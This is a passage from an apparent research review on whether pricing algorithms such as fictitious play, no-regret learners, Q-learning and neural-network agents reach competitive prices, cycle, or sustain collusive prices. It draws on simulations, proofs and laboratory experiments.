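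(ρᵏG − (1 − ρᵏ)g)/(1 − ρ).

This becomes negative when k exceeds

ln((G + g)/g)/ln(1/ρ).

One exceptional round can therefore influence the choice for only a limited time. For ρ = 0.9, that is at most about 7 rounds if G equals g and 29 if G is 20 times g. If one round in 10,000 is exceptional, a seller with G = 20g charges A in at most about 30 of every 10,000 rounds. This share falls in proportion to the frequency of exceptional rounds, as the definition requires.

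The limit grows with the retention factor ρ. For ρ = 0.999 and G = 20g, it is about 3,000 rounds. There is no finite limit at ρ = 1, but Nisan and Zerah's own argument covers that case, so the two arguments together cover every retention factor. They agree with Milgrom and Roberts, whose condition also allows old observations to lose weight. In linear and logit markets, then, the retention factor should not determine whether fictitious play ends near the competitive price.

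The calculation uses only one seller's record, so it applies whether the seller faces one rival or a series of strangers. Unlike Perepelitsa's equation, it doesn't assume that memories are long or that sellers' records are independent. But every seller in the market must follow a rule of this kind, because the elimination of prices stops if some sellers keep charging those that the others expect to disappear.

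### Learners that do not forecast

Fictitious play requires a seller to observe rivals' prices and know its own profit function, but many pricing algorithms observe only the profit from the price they have just charged. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner prove that mean-based algorithms still behave much like fictitious play. If all players use them in a finite game, the share of rounds spent on actions that survive the elimination of dominated actions tends to one, even when payoffs are noisy or players enter at different times. An action can be eliminated if a mixture of other actions dominates it, so the result extends to winner-takes-all demand. In symmetric markets with winner-takes-all, linear or logit demand, the surviving prices are at or close to the Nash price.

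The simulations also include algorithms that the theorem does not cover. Each seller uses one of four algorithms in five two-seller markets, each with 21 possible prices. Each setting has ten runs of 250,000 rounds. Prices end well above the Nash level only when both sellers use a version of UCB (upper confidence bound). This algorithm adds a bonus for rarely tried prices to each price's average profit so far, then chooses the price with the highest total. UCB's high prices vary greatly between runs and are much lower with more than three sellers. Pairs of different algorithms end near the competitive price.

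No external regret, a common guarantee in learning theory, is too weak to produce this outcome. It means that in the long run an algorithm earns at least as much as any single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. Nisan and Zerah show that two such algorithms can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a logit market where every buyer must buy from one of the two sellers. With zero costs and suitable price sensitivity, the Nash price in this market is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, switching together. Each earns 9.95 a round on average. The best fixed price below 10 would earn about 7.06, because it gains little from the rare rounds at 1,000. The best fixed price below 1,000 would earn 9.92, because it sells almost nothing in the other rounds. Neither seller would have earned more by charging one price throughout.

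This is an existence result. When Nisan and Zerah ran two standard algorithms with no external regret for a million rounds in the usual logit market, prices converged to the competitive level.

No swap regret is a stricter guarantee. It requires that a seller could not have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged the first. The sellers in the example don't meet this requirement, since each would earn more by charging 8 whenever it now charges 10. Nisan and Zerah prove that every algorithm with no swap regret is domination-avoiding.

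Winner-takes-all markets show the same contrast. In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any demand that does not rise with price, some pair of algorithms with no external regret gives each seller at least 1/(4e²), or about 3.4%, of monopoly profit. If both algorithms have no swap regret, each seller earns at most the margin of a single step on the price grid. A pair with one algorithm of each kind can still sustain high prices for some forms of demand. With three or more sellers, prices come down if two of them use algorithms with no swap regret.

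Sellers with no external regret can sustain high prices only if they change price together. If each seller's price were statistically independent of its opponent's, the condition that no fixed price does better would define a Nash equilibrium. The arrangement in the example therefore could not occur in a population with random pairing and a stable mix of prices, even if the sellers had only the weaker guarantee.

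### A round robin of seven learners

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues ran the most direct test of forgetful fictitious play against other learners. They paired seven learning algorithms in every combination, including each with itself, in the winner-takes-all market with 21 prices. Each of the 28 pairings ran for ten million periods with ten random seeds, and the results come from the last 250 periods.

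| Algorithm | What it learns from | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Own profit | Favours prices with higher estimated profit |
| BM-RM | Own profit | Aims for no swap regret |
| UCB | Own profit | Highest average profit plus a bonus for rarely tried prices |
| PPO | Own profit and recent prices | Adjusts its pricing rule to raise cumulative profit |
| FTRL | Rival's price | Favours prices that would have earned more in total |
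| Regret matching | Rival's price | Moves towards prices it regrets not having charged |
| Weighted fictitious play | Rival's price | Best response to a forecast with ρ = 0.9 |

The market price (the lower of the two posted prices) ended at or below the highest equilibrium price, 0.126, in 25 of the 28 pairings. The last column below shows how much the two sellers together could have gained per period if each had switched to its best price against the other's recent prices. For comparison, a single seller's monopoly profit is 260.

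| Pairing | Market price | Price index | Possible joint gain per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB and UCB | 0.343 | 0.93 | 217 |
| PPO and weighted fictitious play | 0.219 | 0.46 | 87 |
| UCB and PPO | 0.166 | 0.25 | 47 |
| The other 25 pairings | at most 0.126 | at most 0.10 | at most 7.1 |

None of the three exceptions is close to a one-round equilibrium. Two UCB sellers can stay near the maximum price because they tend to try the same prices at the same time, so each rarely observes what undercutting would earn. PPO optimises cumulative profit, but that alone does not keep prices high, since it ended at competitive prices in five of its seven pairings, including the one with itself.

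The pairing of PPO with weighted fictitious play limits the model's prediction the most. A forgetful seller's forecast follows its rival's recent prices, so a rival that considers future profits might learn to raise that forecast. This would be consistent with Nisan and Zerah's theorem, which requires both sellers to be domination-avoiding. The reported averages cannot establish that PPO learned to raise the forecast.

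Observing the rival's price made learning much faster. When both algorithms in a pair observed it, they reached competitive prices within the first 10,000 periods. When only one did, the median time was 50,000 periods. When neither did, the median was 600,000, and some pairs took several million.

The result for two fictitious-play sellers is weaker evidence than it appears, because it does not test whether forgetful sellers would come down from high prices. The algorithm opened at marginal cost and kept its current price as long as that remained a best response. Two such sellers start in equilibrium, and neither has a reason to move because no price earns a profit against a rival pricing at cost. Fictitious play's pairings with Exp3, BM-RM, UCB, FTRL and regret matching are more informative, because those opponents do not all start at cost and stay there. All five pairings ended at competitive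 prices.

The round robin used only one retention factor, ρ = 0.9, and always matched the same two sellers under winner-takes-all demand. Without a run at ρ = 1 or at other values, we cannot tell how much of the 0.46 in the pairing with PPO was due to forgetting.

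## Price cycles, where forgetting changes the average price

In the linear and logit markets, every path of beliefs ends at the competitive price, so forgetting only affects how soon sellers reach it. Other markets have no price at which sellers could settle, because one of them would gain by leaving any price they shared. These markets have only a mixed equilibrium, in which sellers draw their prices at random from a particular distribution. If learning moves sellers away from that distribution, prices can cycle forever, and forgetting affects the average price as well as the speed.

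### Undercutting and resetting

Limited capacity is one cause of price cycles. Suppose that 100 buyers will each pay up to 1 for one unit, production costs nothing and each of two sellers can supply 70 units. At equal prices each sells 50, while a seller who undercuts slightly sells 70. The higher-priced seller still gets the 30 buyers its rival cannot supply, and can charge them 1. Undercutting is therefore profitable until the price falls to about 0.43, where selling 70 units earns no more than selling 30 units at 1. Below that, a seller earns more by returning to 1, and undercutting starts again.

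Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, though *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) points out that he described "perpetual motion" more than a regular cycle. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole derived regular cycles in 1988 from a different model, in which sellers are far-sighted.

Prices can also cycle without capacity limits if buyers compare few prices, as in a model by Kenneth Burdett and Kenneth Judd. *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2021) uses a version with no production costs in which buyers pay at most 1.80. Two-thirds of buyers see one price, and the rest see two and take the lower. With 100 buyers per seller, about 67 buyers see only a given seller's price, and another 67 see its price and one rival's. The seller therefore sells about 133 units if its price is the lowest in the market and 67 if it is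 the highest.

If all sellers charge 1.80, each sells 100 units and earns 180. A seller who cuts to 1.79 earns 239, and sellers have a similar incentive to undercut every lower common price until it reaches 0.90. At that point, a further cut would earn just under 120, while a seller can earn 120 by charging 1.80 to the buyers who see no other price. In the Nash equilibrium, prices are spread between 0.90 and 1.80 so that each seller earns exactly 120. The average posted price is 1.25 and the median is 1.20.

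Sellers who respond only to the previous round's price never reach this distribution. They lower their prices together in small steps from 1.80 to 0.90, then jump back to 1.80. They spend equal time at each price, so the average is about 1.35, above the Nash average.

With longer memories, the outcome depends on how sales vary with a seller's price rank. Ed Hopkins and Robert Seymour showed that, under a broad class of learning rules, the mixed equilibrium is unstable if the logarithm of sales is a concave function of rank and stable if it is convex. Roughly, it is unstable when the middle price sells almost as well as the lowest, because sellers then have little reason to spread out their prices. The equilibrium in the market above is unstable by this test. If instead 80% of buyers see one price, 10% see two and 10% see three, the cheapest seller sells 130 units, the middle one 97.5 and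 the most expensive 80. The equilibrium is then stable, because the cheapest seller sells many more units than the middle one.

### One path on two clocks

A three-price version of the unstable market shows the effect of memory. The table gives a seller's profit against each price a rival might charge, assuming that sellers charging the same price split the buyers who compare them.

| | Rival charges 1.80 | Rival charges 1.40 | Rival charges 1.10 |
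|---|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.80 | 180 | 120 | 120 |
| Seller charges 1.40 | 187 | 140 | 93 |
| Seller charges 1.10 | 147 | 147 | 110 |

The best response to a price of 1.80 is 1.40, to 1.40 is 1.10, and to 1.10 is 1.80. In the mixed equilibrium, sellers charge 1.80 with probability 0.22, 1.40 with probability 0.41 and 1.10 with probability 0.37, for an average price of 1.38.

Once sellers' beliefs are close together, they all charge the same price and the population equation reduces to dz/dτ = b − z, where z is the shared belief and b the best response to it. Belief in the price that sellers now charge rises until another price becomes the best response. From almost any starting point, beliefs approach this cycle:

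| Price charged | Belief in that price, start to end | Length in τ | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 6% to 63% | ln 2.5 = 0.92 | 28.5% |
| 1.40 | 13% to 78% | ln 4 = 1.39 | 43% |
| 1.10 | 6% to 63% | ln 2.5 = 0.92 | 28.5% |

Nothing in the table depends on μ. Memory only sets the speed of the clock τ. If sellers forget, τ = μt once the weight of their records has settled, and each cycle takes 3.22/(1 − ρ) rounds. That is 322 rounds for ρ = 0.99. If they forget nothing, the weight grows from W₀ to W₀ + t, so

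τ = ln(1 + t/W₀).

A cycle then ends only when the record has grown by a factor of e^3.22, or about 25. A seller that has 100 observations when it starts charging 1.80 keeps that price for 150 rounds, then charges 1.40 for 750 rounds and 1.10 for 1,500. Its next spell at 1.80 lasts 3,750 rounds.

Forgetful sellers repeat the same cycle at a steady pace, so their average price settles at 1.43, above the Nash average of 1.38. When sellers forget nothing, there is no long-run average because each new phase lasts long enough to outweigh most of what came before. The average of all prices so far keeps moving between 1.24 and 1.58, passing the Nash average twice in every cycle.

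Slower forgetting doesn't remove the difference. If the market runs for many cycles, the average price stays close to 1.43 whether the memory is a thousand rounds or a million, but with perfect memory there is no long-run average. An observer could not tell a very long memory from a perfect one in less than one cycle.

### The time average of the Shapley polygon

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) prove a general version of this result in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*. The closed loop that beliefs follow is called a Shapley polygon, after Lloyd Shapley. The average of play over one circuit of the loop, with time measured in τ, is the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP).

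The theorem covers monocyclic games, which are defined using adjusted payoffs. A player's adjusted payoff is the original payoff minus what the player would have earned by matching the opponent's action. Against each action, exactly one reply must have a positive adjusted payoff and every other non-matching reply a negative one, and the positive replies must form a single loop through all the actions. The game must also have a mixed equilibrium that uses every action and gives a negative expected adjusted payoff. In the three-price market that expected payoff is −4.6, so the theorem applies.

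Under these conditions, the best-response path leads to a Shapley polygon from almost every starting belief. When players have a constant retention factor ρ, the long-run average of play approaches the TASP as ρ approaches 1. The same holds for players who respond with some randomness, if the randomness also shrinks to zero. When players weight all past play equally, Benaïm and colleagues find that the average typically does not converge.

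They also show that average payoffs on the cycle exceed the equilibrium payoff when matching always yields zero. In a price game, the profit from matching depends on the price, so the two payoffs have to be compared directly. Sellers in the three-price market earn 143 a round on the cycle and 133 in equilibrium. Since every buyer buys one unit in either case, buyers pay an average of 1.43 on the cycle and 1.33 in equilibrium. This gap is wider than the gap between posted prices, because buyers can find a cheaper seller in equilibrium but not when all sellers change their prices together.

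The proof assumes a large population in which everyone observes the whole population's play and holds the same belief. Perepelitsa's agents see only their own opponents, but their beliefs still approach one another in the mean-field limit, so the result should also hold for them if memories are long. No published proof appears to cover this case.

A realistic list of prices is a more serious obstacle. Any price between 1.35 and 1.80 earns more against 1.80 than matching it does, so a list in one-cent steps has dozens of profitable replies to 1.80, and the game is no longer monocyclic. Simulations suggest that cycles survive. *The dynamic instability of dispersed price equilibria* (Lahkar, 2011) finds limit cycles in a finite-price version of the Burdett-Judd model that persist as the list approaches a continuous range. In that version, every equilibrium with dispersed prices is unstable when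 sellers respond with some randomness, so the boundary between stable and unstable markets may depend on modelling details.

The TASP can be far from the Nash equilibrium or very close to it. Benaïm and colleagues expect it to be close in models of price dispersion, which would explain why average prices in earlier experiments were near equilibrium even though prices kept cycling. The three-price market fits that expectation, with a gap of 0.05, or a price index of 0.12.

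### Cycles in the laboratory

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, chose a game in which the two predictions are far apart. It is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, "Dumb". Dumb is never the best reply to any single action, but players choose it half the time in the Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play ends in a cycle that never includes Dumb in the unstable version of the game, and leads to equilibrium in the stable version. In the experiment, 144 people played in groups of twelve and were matched at random for 80 rounds. This is close to the arrangement in the population model, except that everyone also saw how often the whole group had chosen each action.

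| Treatment | Nash prediction for Dumb | TASP prediction | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high pay | 50% | 0% | 26% |
| Unstable, low pay | 50% | 0% | 37% |
| Stable, high pay | 50% | none | 38% |
| Stable, low pay | 50% | none | 42% |

People chose Dumb less often in the unstable game than in the stable one, as learning theory predicts. Higher pay should make people respond more strongly to payoffs, lowering the share of Dumb in the unstable game and raising it in the stable one. The share was lower with high pay in both games, though the difference in the stable game was not statistically significant. The levels of the share fit neither prediction. People also chose Dumb more often as the sessions went on, even in the unstable game, where it should have disappeared.

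To estimate memory, Cason and colleagues fitted weighted fictitious play with random errors to the choices in the same experiment. They estimated a retention factor of 0.83 in the unstable game with high pay and at or near 1 in the other three treatments. But a more flexible model fitted much better. According to that model, people learned almost entirely from payoffs they had received, whereas a fictitious-play agent also counts what its other actions would have earned. The cycles in people's choices are therefore weak evidence that they use forgetful fictitious play.

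In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), groups of eight played three-action games, most of them in continuous time. Nash equilibrium predicts an average payoff of 48 in every game, and the TASP predicts 51.1 in the unstable ones. Average payoffs were 48.8 to 50.7 in the unstable treatments and 47.6 to 48.0 in the stable ones. When the experimenters rearranged the payoffs to reverse the loop of best responses, play cycled in the opposite direction. Cycles were smaller in the stable game but persisted, which theory does not predict.

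The 2021 price experiment used the stable and unstable Burdett-Judd markets described above. It had 233 sellers, 53 of them business professionals studying for an MBA, in 38 markets of six sellers and one of five. Each seller could move a slider between 0 and 1.80 at any time during periods of 90 or 150 seconds, while a computer played the buyers. Prices moved to their targets at one of three speeds. Under full information, sellers saw the other sellers' prices and a line showing what they would earn at every price of their own. Some of the other groups saw the prices but not the line, and the rest saw neither.

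Cason and colleagues do not calculate a TASP for these markets. A rough substitute is the average price in the simple cycle where sellers undercut the last price in small steps, which is the midpoint of the cycle's price range. This midpoint is above the Nash median in the unstable market and slightly below it in the stable one.

| Market | Nash median | Average over an undercutting cycle | Observed median, full information | Observed median, limited information |
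|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.32 to 1.34 | 1.36 to 1.39 |
| Stable | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.47 to 1.50 | 1.53 to 1.55 |

Under full information, prices in the unstable market were much closer to the cycle's average than to the Nash median, with a price index of about 0.2 measured from the median. In the stable market, prices did not differ significantly from the Nash median, but the two benchmarks there are too close together to distinguish.

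To detect cycles, the experimenters tracked the median price and the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In a learning cycle, the spread narrows as sellers undercut one another and widens when a few jump to high prices. Under full information, markets moved in this order three to four times as often as in the reverse order. With fast price changes, the cycles were 67% larger in the unstable market than in the stable one. The cycles did not fade within a period in either market, and professionals also produced them.

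Cycling probably doesn't fully explain the high prices in the unstable market. When a seller's best response was below its current price, the seller left its target unchanged 53% of the time, compared with 43% when the best response was above. A small cut usually reduces profit until it takes the seller below a rival, so sellers who search by making small adjustments on the slider are slow to lower their prices. In the stable market with limited information, up to 14% of posted prices were at the maximum of 1.80. Slowness to cut prices could raise the average even without a cycle. The experiment supports the prediction that unstable markets cycle, but it doesn't test the effect of forgetting because it never varied how much sellers remembered.

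### Whether cycling is tacit collusion

Under Harrington's definition, a cycle of this kind is not collusion. Forgetful sellers raise their prices to 1.80 when that is the best response to their forecasts, and cut them when a lower price is. A cut leads to further cuts, but these are profitable for the sellers who make them, and no seller avoids cutting its price for fear of them. Under the looser definition, the 1.43 in the three-price market would count as collusion.

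*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), by contrast, finds that when designers use Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error how much each action is worth, one designer always gains by moving away from the learning settings that the others use. Settings chosen separately for profit would therefore be poorly suited to cycles, and a cycle with high average prices would be evidence that the designers had colluded. This finding comes from a routing game and is applied to pricing only by analogy.

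Part of this argument applies to fictitious play. In the three-price market, a seller who responded to the others' current price instead of a long record would earn about 150 a round, while the rest earned 143. Fudenberg and Takahashi similarly doubt that agents would keep treating their environment as stationary once it had settled into a cycle. In the price experiment, sellers who changed their prices more often earned more, with a rank correlation of 0.37.

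But if all sellers shortened their memories, the three-price cycle would speed up instead of disappearing. With memories of a single round, they would charge each price a third of the time, and the average price would still be 1.43. Designers who each pursued their own profit could arrive at such a cycle, and the people in the laboratory produced cycles even though they had no learning settings to agree on.

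High prices can arise without punishment even when prices stop cycling. *The Stability of Price Dispersion under Seller and Consumer Learning* (Hopkins and Seymour, 1999) finds that when buyers also learn, the only stable outcome is the monopoly price.

Some price cycles do involve sellers who take their rivals' reactions into account. In the model of Maskin and Tirole, a seller raises its price at a cost to itself because it expects the other to follow. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, describe equilibria between pricing rules in which one seller always resets the price and the other takes advantage of this. In one, the resetter earns 1.95 a period and its rival 3.17. The saw-tooth path of prices can look much the same in all these cases, and it also appears among the memoryless Q-learning sellers of *Memoryless Algorithmic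 Collusion* (2024). Telling the cases apart requires knowing whether a seller raises its price because that pays immediately, given its forecast, or because it expects the increase to change what its rivals do next.

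## High prices sustained by expected retaliation

A seller with foresight can keep its price high, even when a cut would raise its profit immediately, if it expects the cut to lower its later profits. Most simulations of this behaviour use Q-learning.

### How Q-learning values a price cut

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each combination of a state s and a price a. In a pricing market, the state is usually the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. The entry estimates the discounted profit from charging a now and choosing well afterwards. After charging a, earning π and reaching a new state s′, the algorithm changes that one entry:

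new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

The maximum is over the prices a′ available in the new state, and δ is patience. The learning rate α is the weight on the newest observation, so an updated entry keeps a share 1 − α of its old value, much as an observation in fictitious play keeps a share ρ of its weight. But an entry changes only when the algorithm returns to the entry's state and charges the same price again.

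Suppose both sellers in the logit market charge 1.78. Each earns about 0.322 a round, which is worth 6.44 if it lasts for ever and δ is 0.95. One seller then tries 1.62, which earns 0.353. Let its current estimate for this cut be 6.50, and let the best entry for the new state be 6.20, because the rival tends to price low after a cut. With α = 0.15, the new estimate is

0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.353 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.46.

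If the other numbers stay the same, further trials move the estimate towards 6.24. Staying at 1.78 then has the higher estimated value, even though the cut raised the algorithm's profit in that round. The algorithm has no model of the rival and no concept of punishment, so the rival's reaction affects its choice only through the value of the state that follows the cut.

### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues used these values of α and δ in their main experiment. Two algorithms competed in the logit market with 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each algorithm's state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. In round t, it picked a price at random with probability e^(−βt) and otherwise used its table. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, that probability is 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. Each of the 1,000 sessions ended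 once both algorithms' highest-valued price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

The average profit index was 0.85, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the experimenters tried 10,000 other combinations of learning rate and exploration. Prices ended up constant in 64% of sessions and alternated between two values in most of the others. In about half of the sessions, each algorithm was playing a best response to the other's final pricing rule, at least in the states the pair visited.

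Patience had a large effect. When δ fell to 0.35, the profit index dropped to 0.16, barely above the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce. The index rose slightly as δ fell further, which contradicts the theory of collusion. Calvano and colleagues suspect this happens because a lower δ also gives new observations more weight relative to old ones in the update formula.

Timo Klein (2021) found that Q-learning led to high prices in a market where two sellers take turns setting prices, as in the model of Maskin and Tirole. Each price lasts for two rounds, and a seller responds to the rival's current price. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, describe the outcome as either a collusive equilibrium or a price cycle above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues caution that holding prices fixed for two rounds may make coordination easier,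 and that real pricing software can react faster.

### A forced price cut

To find out what keeps prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. Both algorithms then followed their learned rules. The table shows what happened when both had been charging 1.78, the most common price among pairs in which both algorithms settled on the same price.

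| Forced price | Rival's next price | Cutter's next price | Change in cutter's discounted profit | Cases in which the cut did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.56 | −4% | 99% |
| 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.55 | −3% | 96% |
| 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.55 | −3% | 98% |

The rival drops its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the cut, and prices usually return to their old level within five to seven rounds. A seller who cuts to 1.62 earns an extra 0.03 at once but loses about 0.07 in a single round with both prices near 1.54. Even a short period of low prices therefore makes the cut unprofitable.

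Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. Their best argument is how the sellers respond to small price cuts. When one seller lowers its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both then drop to about 1.55, a much larger cut than the first. We would not expect this from a stable system drifting back to its resting point. Across the settings they tried, the rival also cut its price more where profits were higher (correlation 0.76).

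### Why state memory is not enough

Q-learning falls outside Nisan and Zerah's no-collusion theorem because it takes future profits into account, not because its prices depend on recent prices.

A fictitious-play seller that keeps a separate record for each of the 225 price pairs could learn that its rival charges 1.78 after a round in which both charged 1.78, and 1.54 after a cut. It would then charge about 1.60 when it expects the rival to charge 1.78, and about 1.50 when it expects 1.54. The seller would predict the retaliation correctly but still cut its price, because it compares prices only by their profit in the current round.

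Setting δ to 0 in the Q-learning formula has the same effect because it removes the value of the next state. Foresight makes collusion possible but does not guarantee it, since two PPO sellers charged competitive prices.

### An audit of the punishment interpretation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms for two million rounds each, then switched off learning and exploration. They reproduced the response to a forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs. On average, it raised profit by 0.035 in the round it was made and lowered discounted profit afterwards by 0.208.

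They then tested whether the rival's response works as a punishment. Most rivals also cut their prices when the other seller raises its own, typically from 1.78 to about 1.51, which is much the same drop as when the other seller cuts. The response is therefore not specific to undercutting. It could still be a punishment, because a rule that responds to any departure from an established price can be part of an equilibrium.

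In another test, each of the 2,048 algorithms faced a scripted seller that charged a high price until its opponent undercut it, then charged the Nash price for ever. Within four rounds, 77% of the algorithms undercut the scripted seller, and they never returned to the high price. They evidently have no general ability to recognise an opponent that punishes price cuts. However, none had trained against permanent punishment, so the result is weaker evidence about whether they had learned to avoid their own partner's shorter reactions.

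The return to high prices is weak evidence too. In 914 pairs, the two pricing rules lead to the same final prices, or the same cycle, from all 225 states, so prices come back after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found this in 92% of their sessions and took it to mean that the algorithms reliably restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared their pairs with tables of random numbers. The random pairs also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took 14 rounds on average instead of 5.

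The researchers wrote two proper punishment rules by hand, one that eventually stops punishing and one that never does. Both fit in a table of the same size, so the table's size doesn't explain the lack of such a rule.

### Cuts that do pay

A seller can also depart from a high price for more than one round. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's most profitable sequence of prices against its partner's fixed rule. Switching to that sequence raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and at least one seller could gain in every pair but one. If the rival charged 1.78 in every round, undercutting it each time would raise profit by only about 10%, so some of these sequences probably lead the rival to charge more. Others may correct an unequal split of profits between partners.

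These gains seem to contradict the 2020 finding that about half of the sessions end in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only a single price change, after which the seller returns to its learned rule. A seller can pass that check and still gain from a longer plan, because its learned rule may respond badly to the situation after a price cut. But Calvano and colleagues describe their check as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final rule, which would also cover longer plans.

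Training may also account for part of the difference. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed number of rounds, with regular resets, rather than until their rules were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the 2020 standard, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to estimate how often the original experiment reached a true equilibrium.

Their own explanation for the high prices is that the algorithms stop testing alternatives. As random exploration fades, a pair visits only a few states, and the entries for the other states in each table stay poorly trained. A finer price grid spreads the same amount of exploration over more states, and the price index falls from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. If both sellers charge the same price, a price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.37. Calvano and colleagues report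 a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices, so the effect of the grid seems to depend heavily on how long the algorithms train.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives theoretical support to the idea that limited exploration can keep prices high. It analyses a version of Q-learning with bounded experimentation and finds that stable high prices may or may not be consistent with equilibrium incentives.

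The effect of patience is harder to reconcile with this explanation. In a 2023 follow-up paper, Calvano and colleagues cited this effect, along with the response to cuts, as evidence that the collusion was genuine. If prices stayed high only because the algorithms had stopped experimenting, it is not obvious why making them less patient should remove nearly all the extra profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cannot address this, because they kept patience fixed, at δ = 0.95. The evidence best fits limited deterrence, in which the partner's reaction makes simple cuts unprofitable but would not stop a seller that could plan several rounds ahead.

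### New partners

Whatever keeps prices high is mostly specific to the two algorithms that trained together. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained algorithms new partners, with learning on and exploration off, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

In the re-matching test described earlier, with learning still switched off, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that new partners averaged a price index of 0.134 over 2,000 random matchings. If both sellers charge the same price, that corresponds to a profit index of about 0.22, which agrees well with the initial fall in the 2020 experiment. Algorithms from pairs that had reached the same price did no better, with an index of 0.138. To keep prices high, two rules must therefore not only share a price level but also respond to each other in a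 way that returns them to it.

### Neural networks in place of tables

A Q-learning table treats 1.62 and 1.66 as unrelated prices, so an algorithm can't apply what it learns about one to the other. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaces the table with neural networks that generalise between nearby prices. Its algorithm, soft actor-critic, uses one network to choose prices and another to estimate their long-run value. It maximises average profit over time, so it has no discount factor.

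These algorithms learned in about 50,000 rounds, or roughly six years if prices change hourly, whereas Q-learning needs about a million. Their prices were lower, and their mean profit index over 100 runs was about 0.30, below the 0.40 that Frick gives as a benchmark for uniform pricing.

Frick repeated the forced-cut test and found that the cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases. In those cases, the rival lowered its price for one round, and then both sellers gradually raised their prices again. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were close to competitive, the cut had already been unprofitable in 41% of cases, so deterrence did not become more common as prices rose. When the cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

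One run provides clearer evidence of learned punishment than the Q-learning pairs do. Its pricing rules have two resting points, one at a high price and one near the Nash price. Prices return to the high point after a small cut but settle near the Nash price after a large one. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the cut, unlike in the 914 pairs that always returned to the same prices. Frick did not calculate the best multi-round plan against these rules or test them with new partners, so it is unclear whether they would pass the tests that most Q-learning pairs failed.

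PPO behaved differently in the same market. Frick reports that PPO reached a profit index above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that PPO's prices moved towards the Nash price, even with differentiated products. The two studies use different settings, and the high prices after 5,000 rounds may reflect only an early stage of learning.

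Retaliation can also appear in a market where high prices do not depend on it. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated four power generators that learned to bid into an electricity network. Each generator's neural network bid on its own, but the networks that evaluated its bids could use information about all the generators during training. The researchers forced a deviation in three market settings they had selected as the most suspicious. In two of them, rivals bid lower and then returned to their earlier bids.

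When Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the generators again with little memory and almost no patience, this reaction disappeared, but bids stayed about as high as before. They attribute the high bids to limited transmission capacity, which gives some generators market power even if they ignore the future. Finding punishment in a market is therefore not enough to show that it causes the high prices there.

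### Raising a forecast without threats

A seller with foresight can keep prices high without retaliating. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a winner-takes-all market with no production costs, a maximum price of 1 and a fixed demand of 1. One seller uses an algorithm with no external regret. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever the first seller does.

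Suppose the random seller chooses its price uniformly between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average and does best at p = 0.5. The learner then earns 0.25 a round, and the random seller earns 0.125 from the rounds in which its price is below 0.5. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

The random seller can do better by making the learner almost indifferent between many prices. Let it charge more than p with probability c/p for every p between c and 1, and exactly 1 with probability c. Any price in that range then earns the learner c. If the learner charges just under 1, the random seller earns

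∫ p (c/p²) dp from c to 1, which equals c ln(1/c).

Each seller earns the most at c = 1/e, where it earns 1/e, or about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same price numerically for markets with up to 200 permitted prices. A slightly higher chance of charging 1 would make the learner choose a price just below 1.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that when one seller uses a learning algorithm with no external regret, prices are high if the second seller's strategy earns at least as much as uniform random pricing would, and that the learner also profits. If the learner has no swap regret, the second seller can do no better in the long run than to keep drawing prices from the best fixed distribution. Both sellers then respond optimally to each other, and neither makes a threat. The researchers therefore argue that the usual definition of collusion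 may be too narrow.

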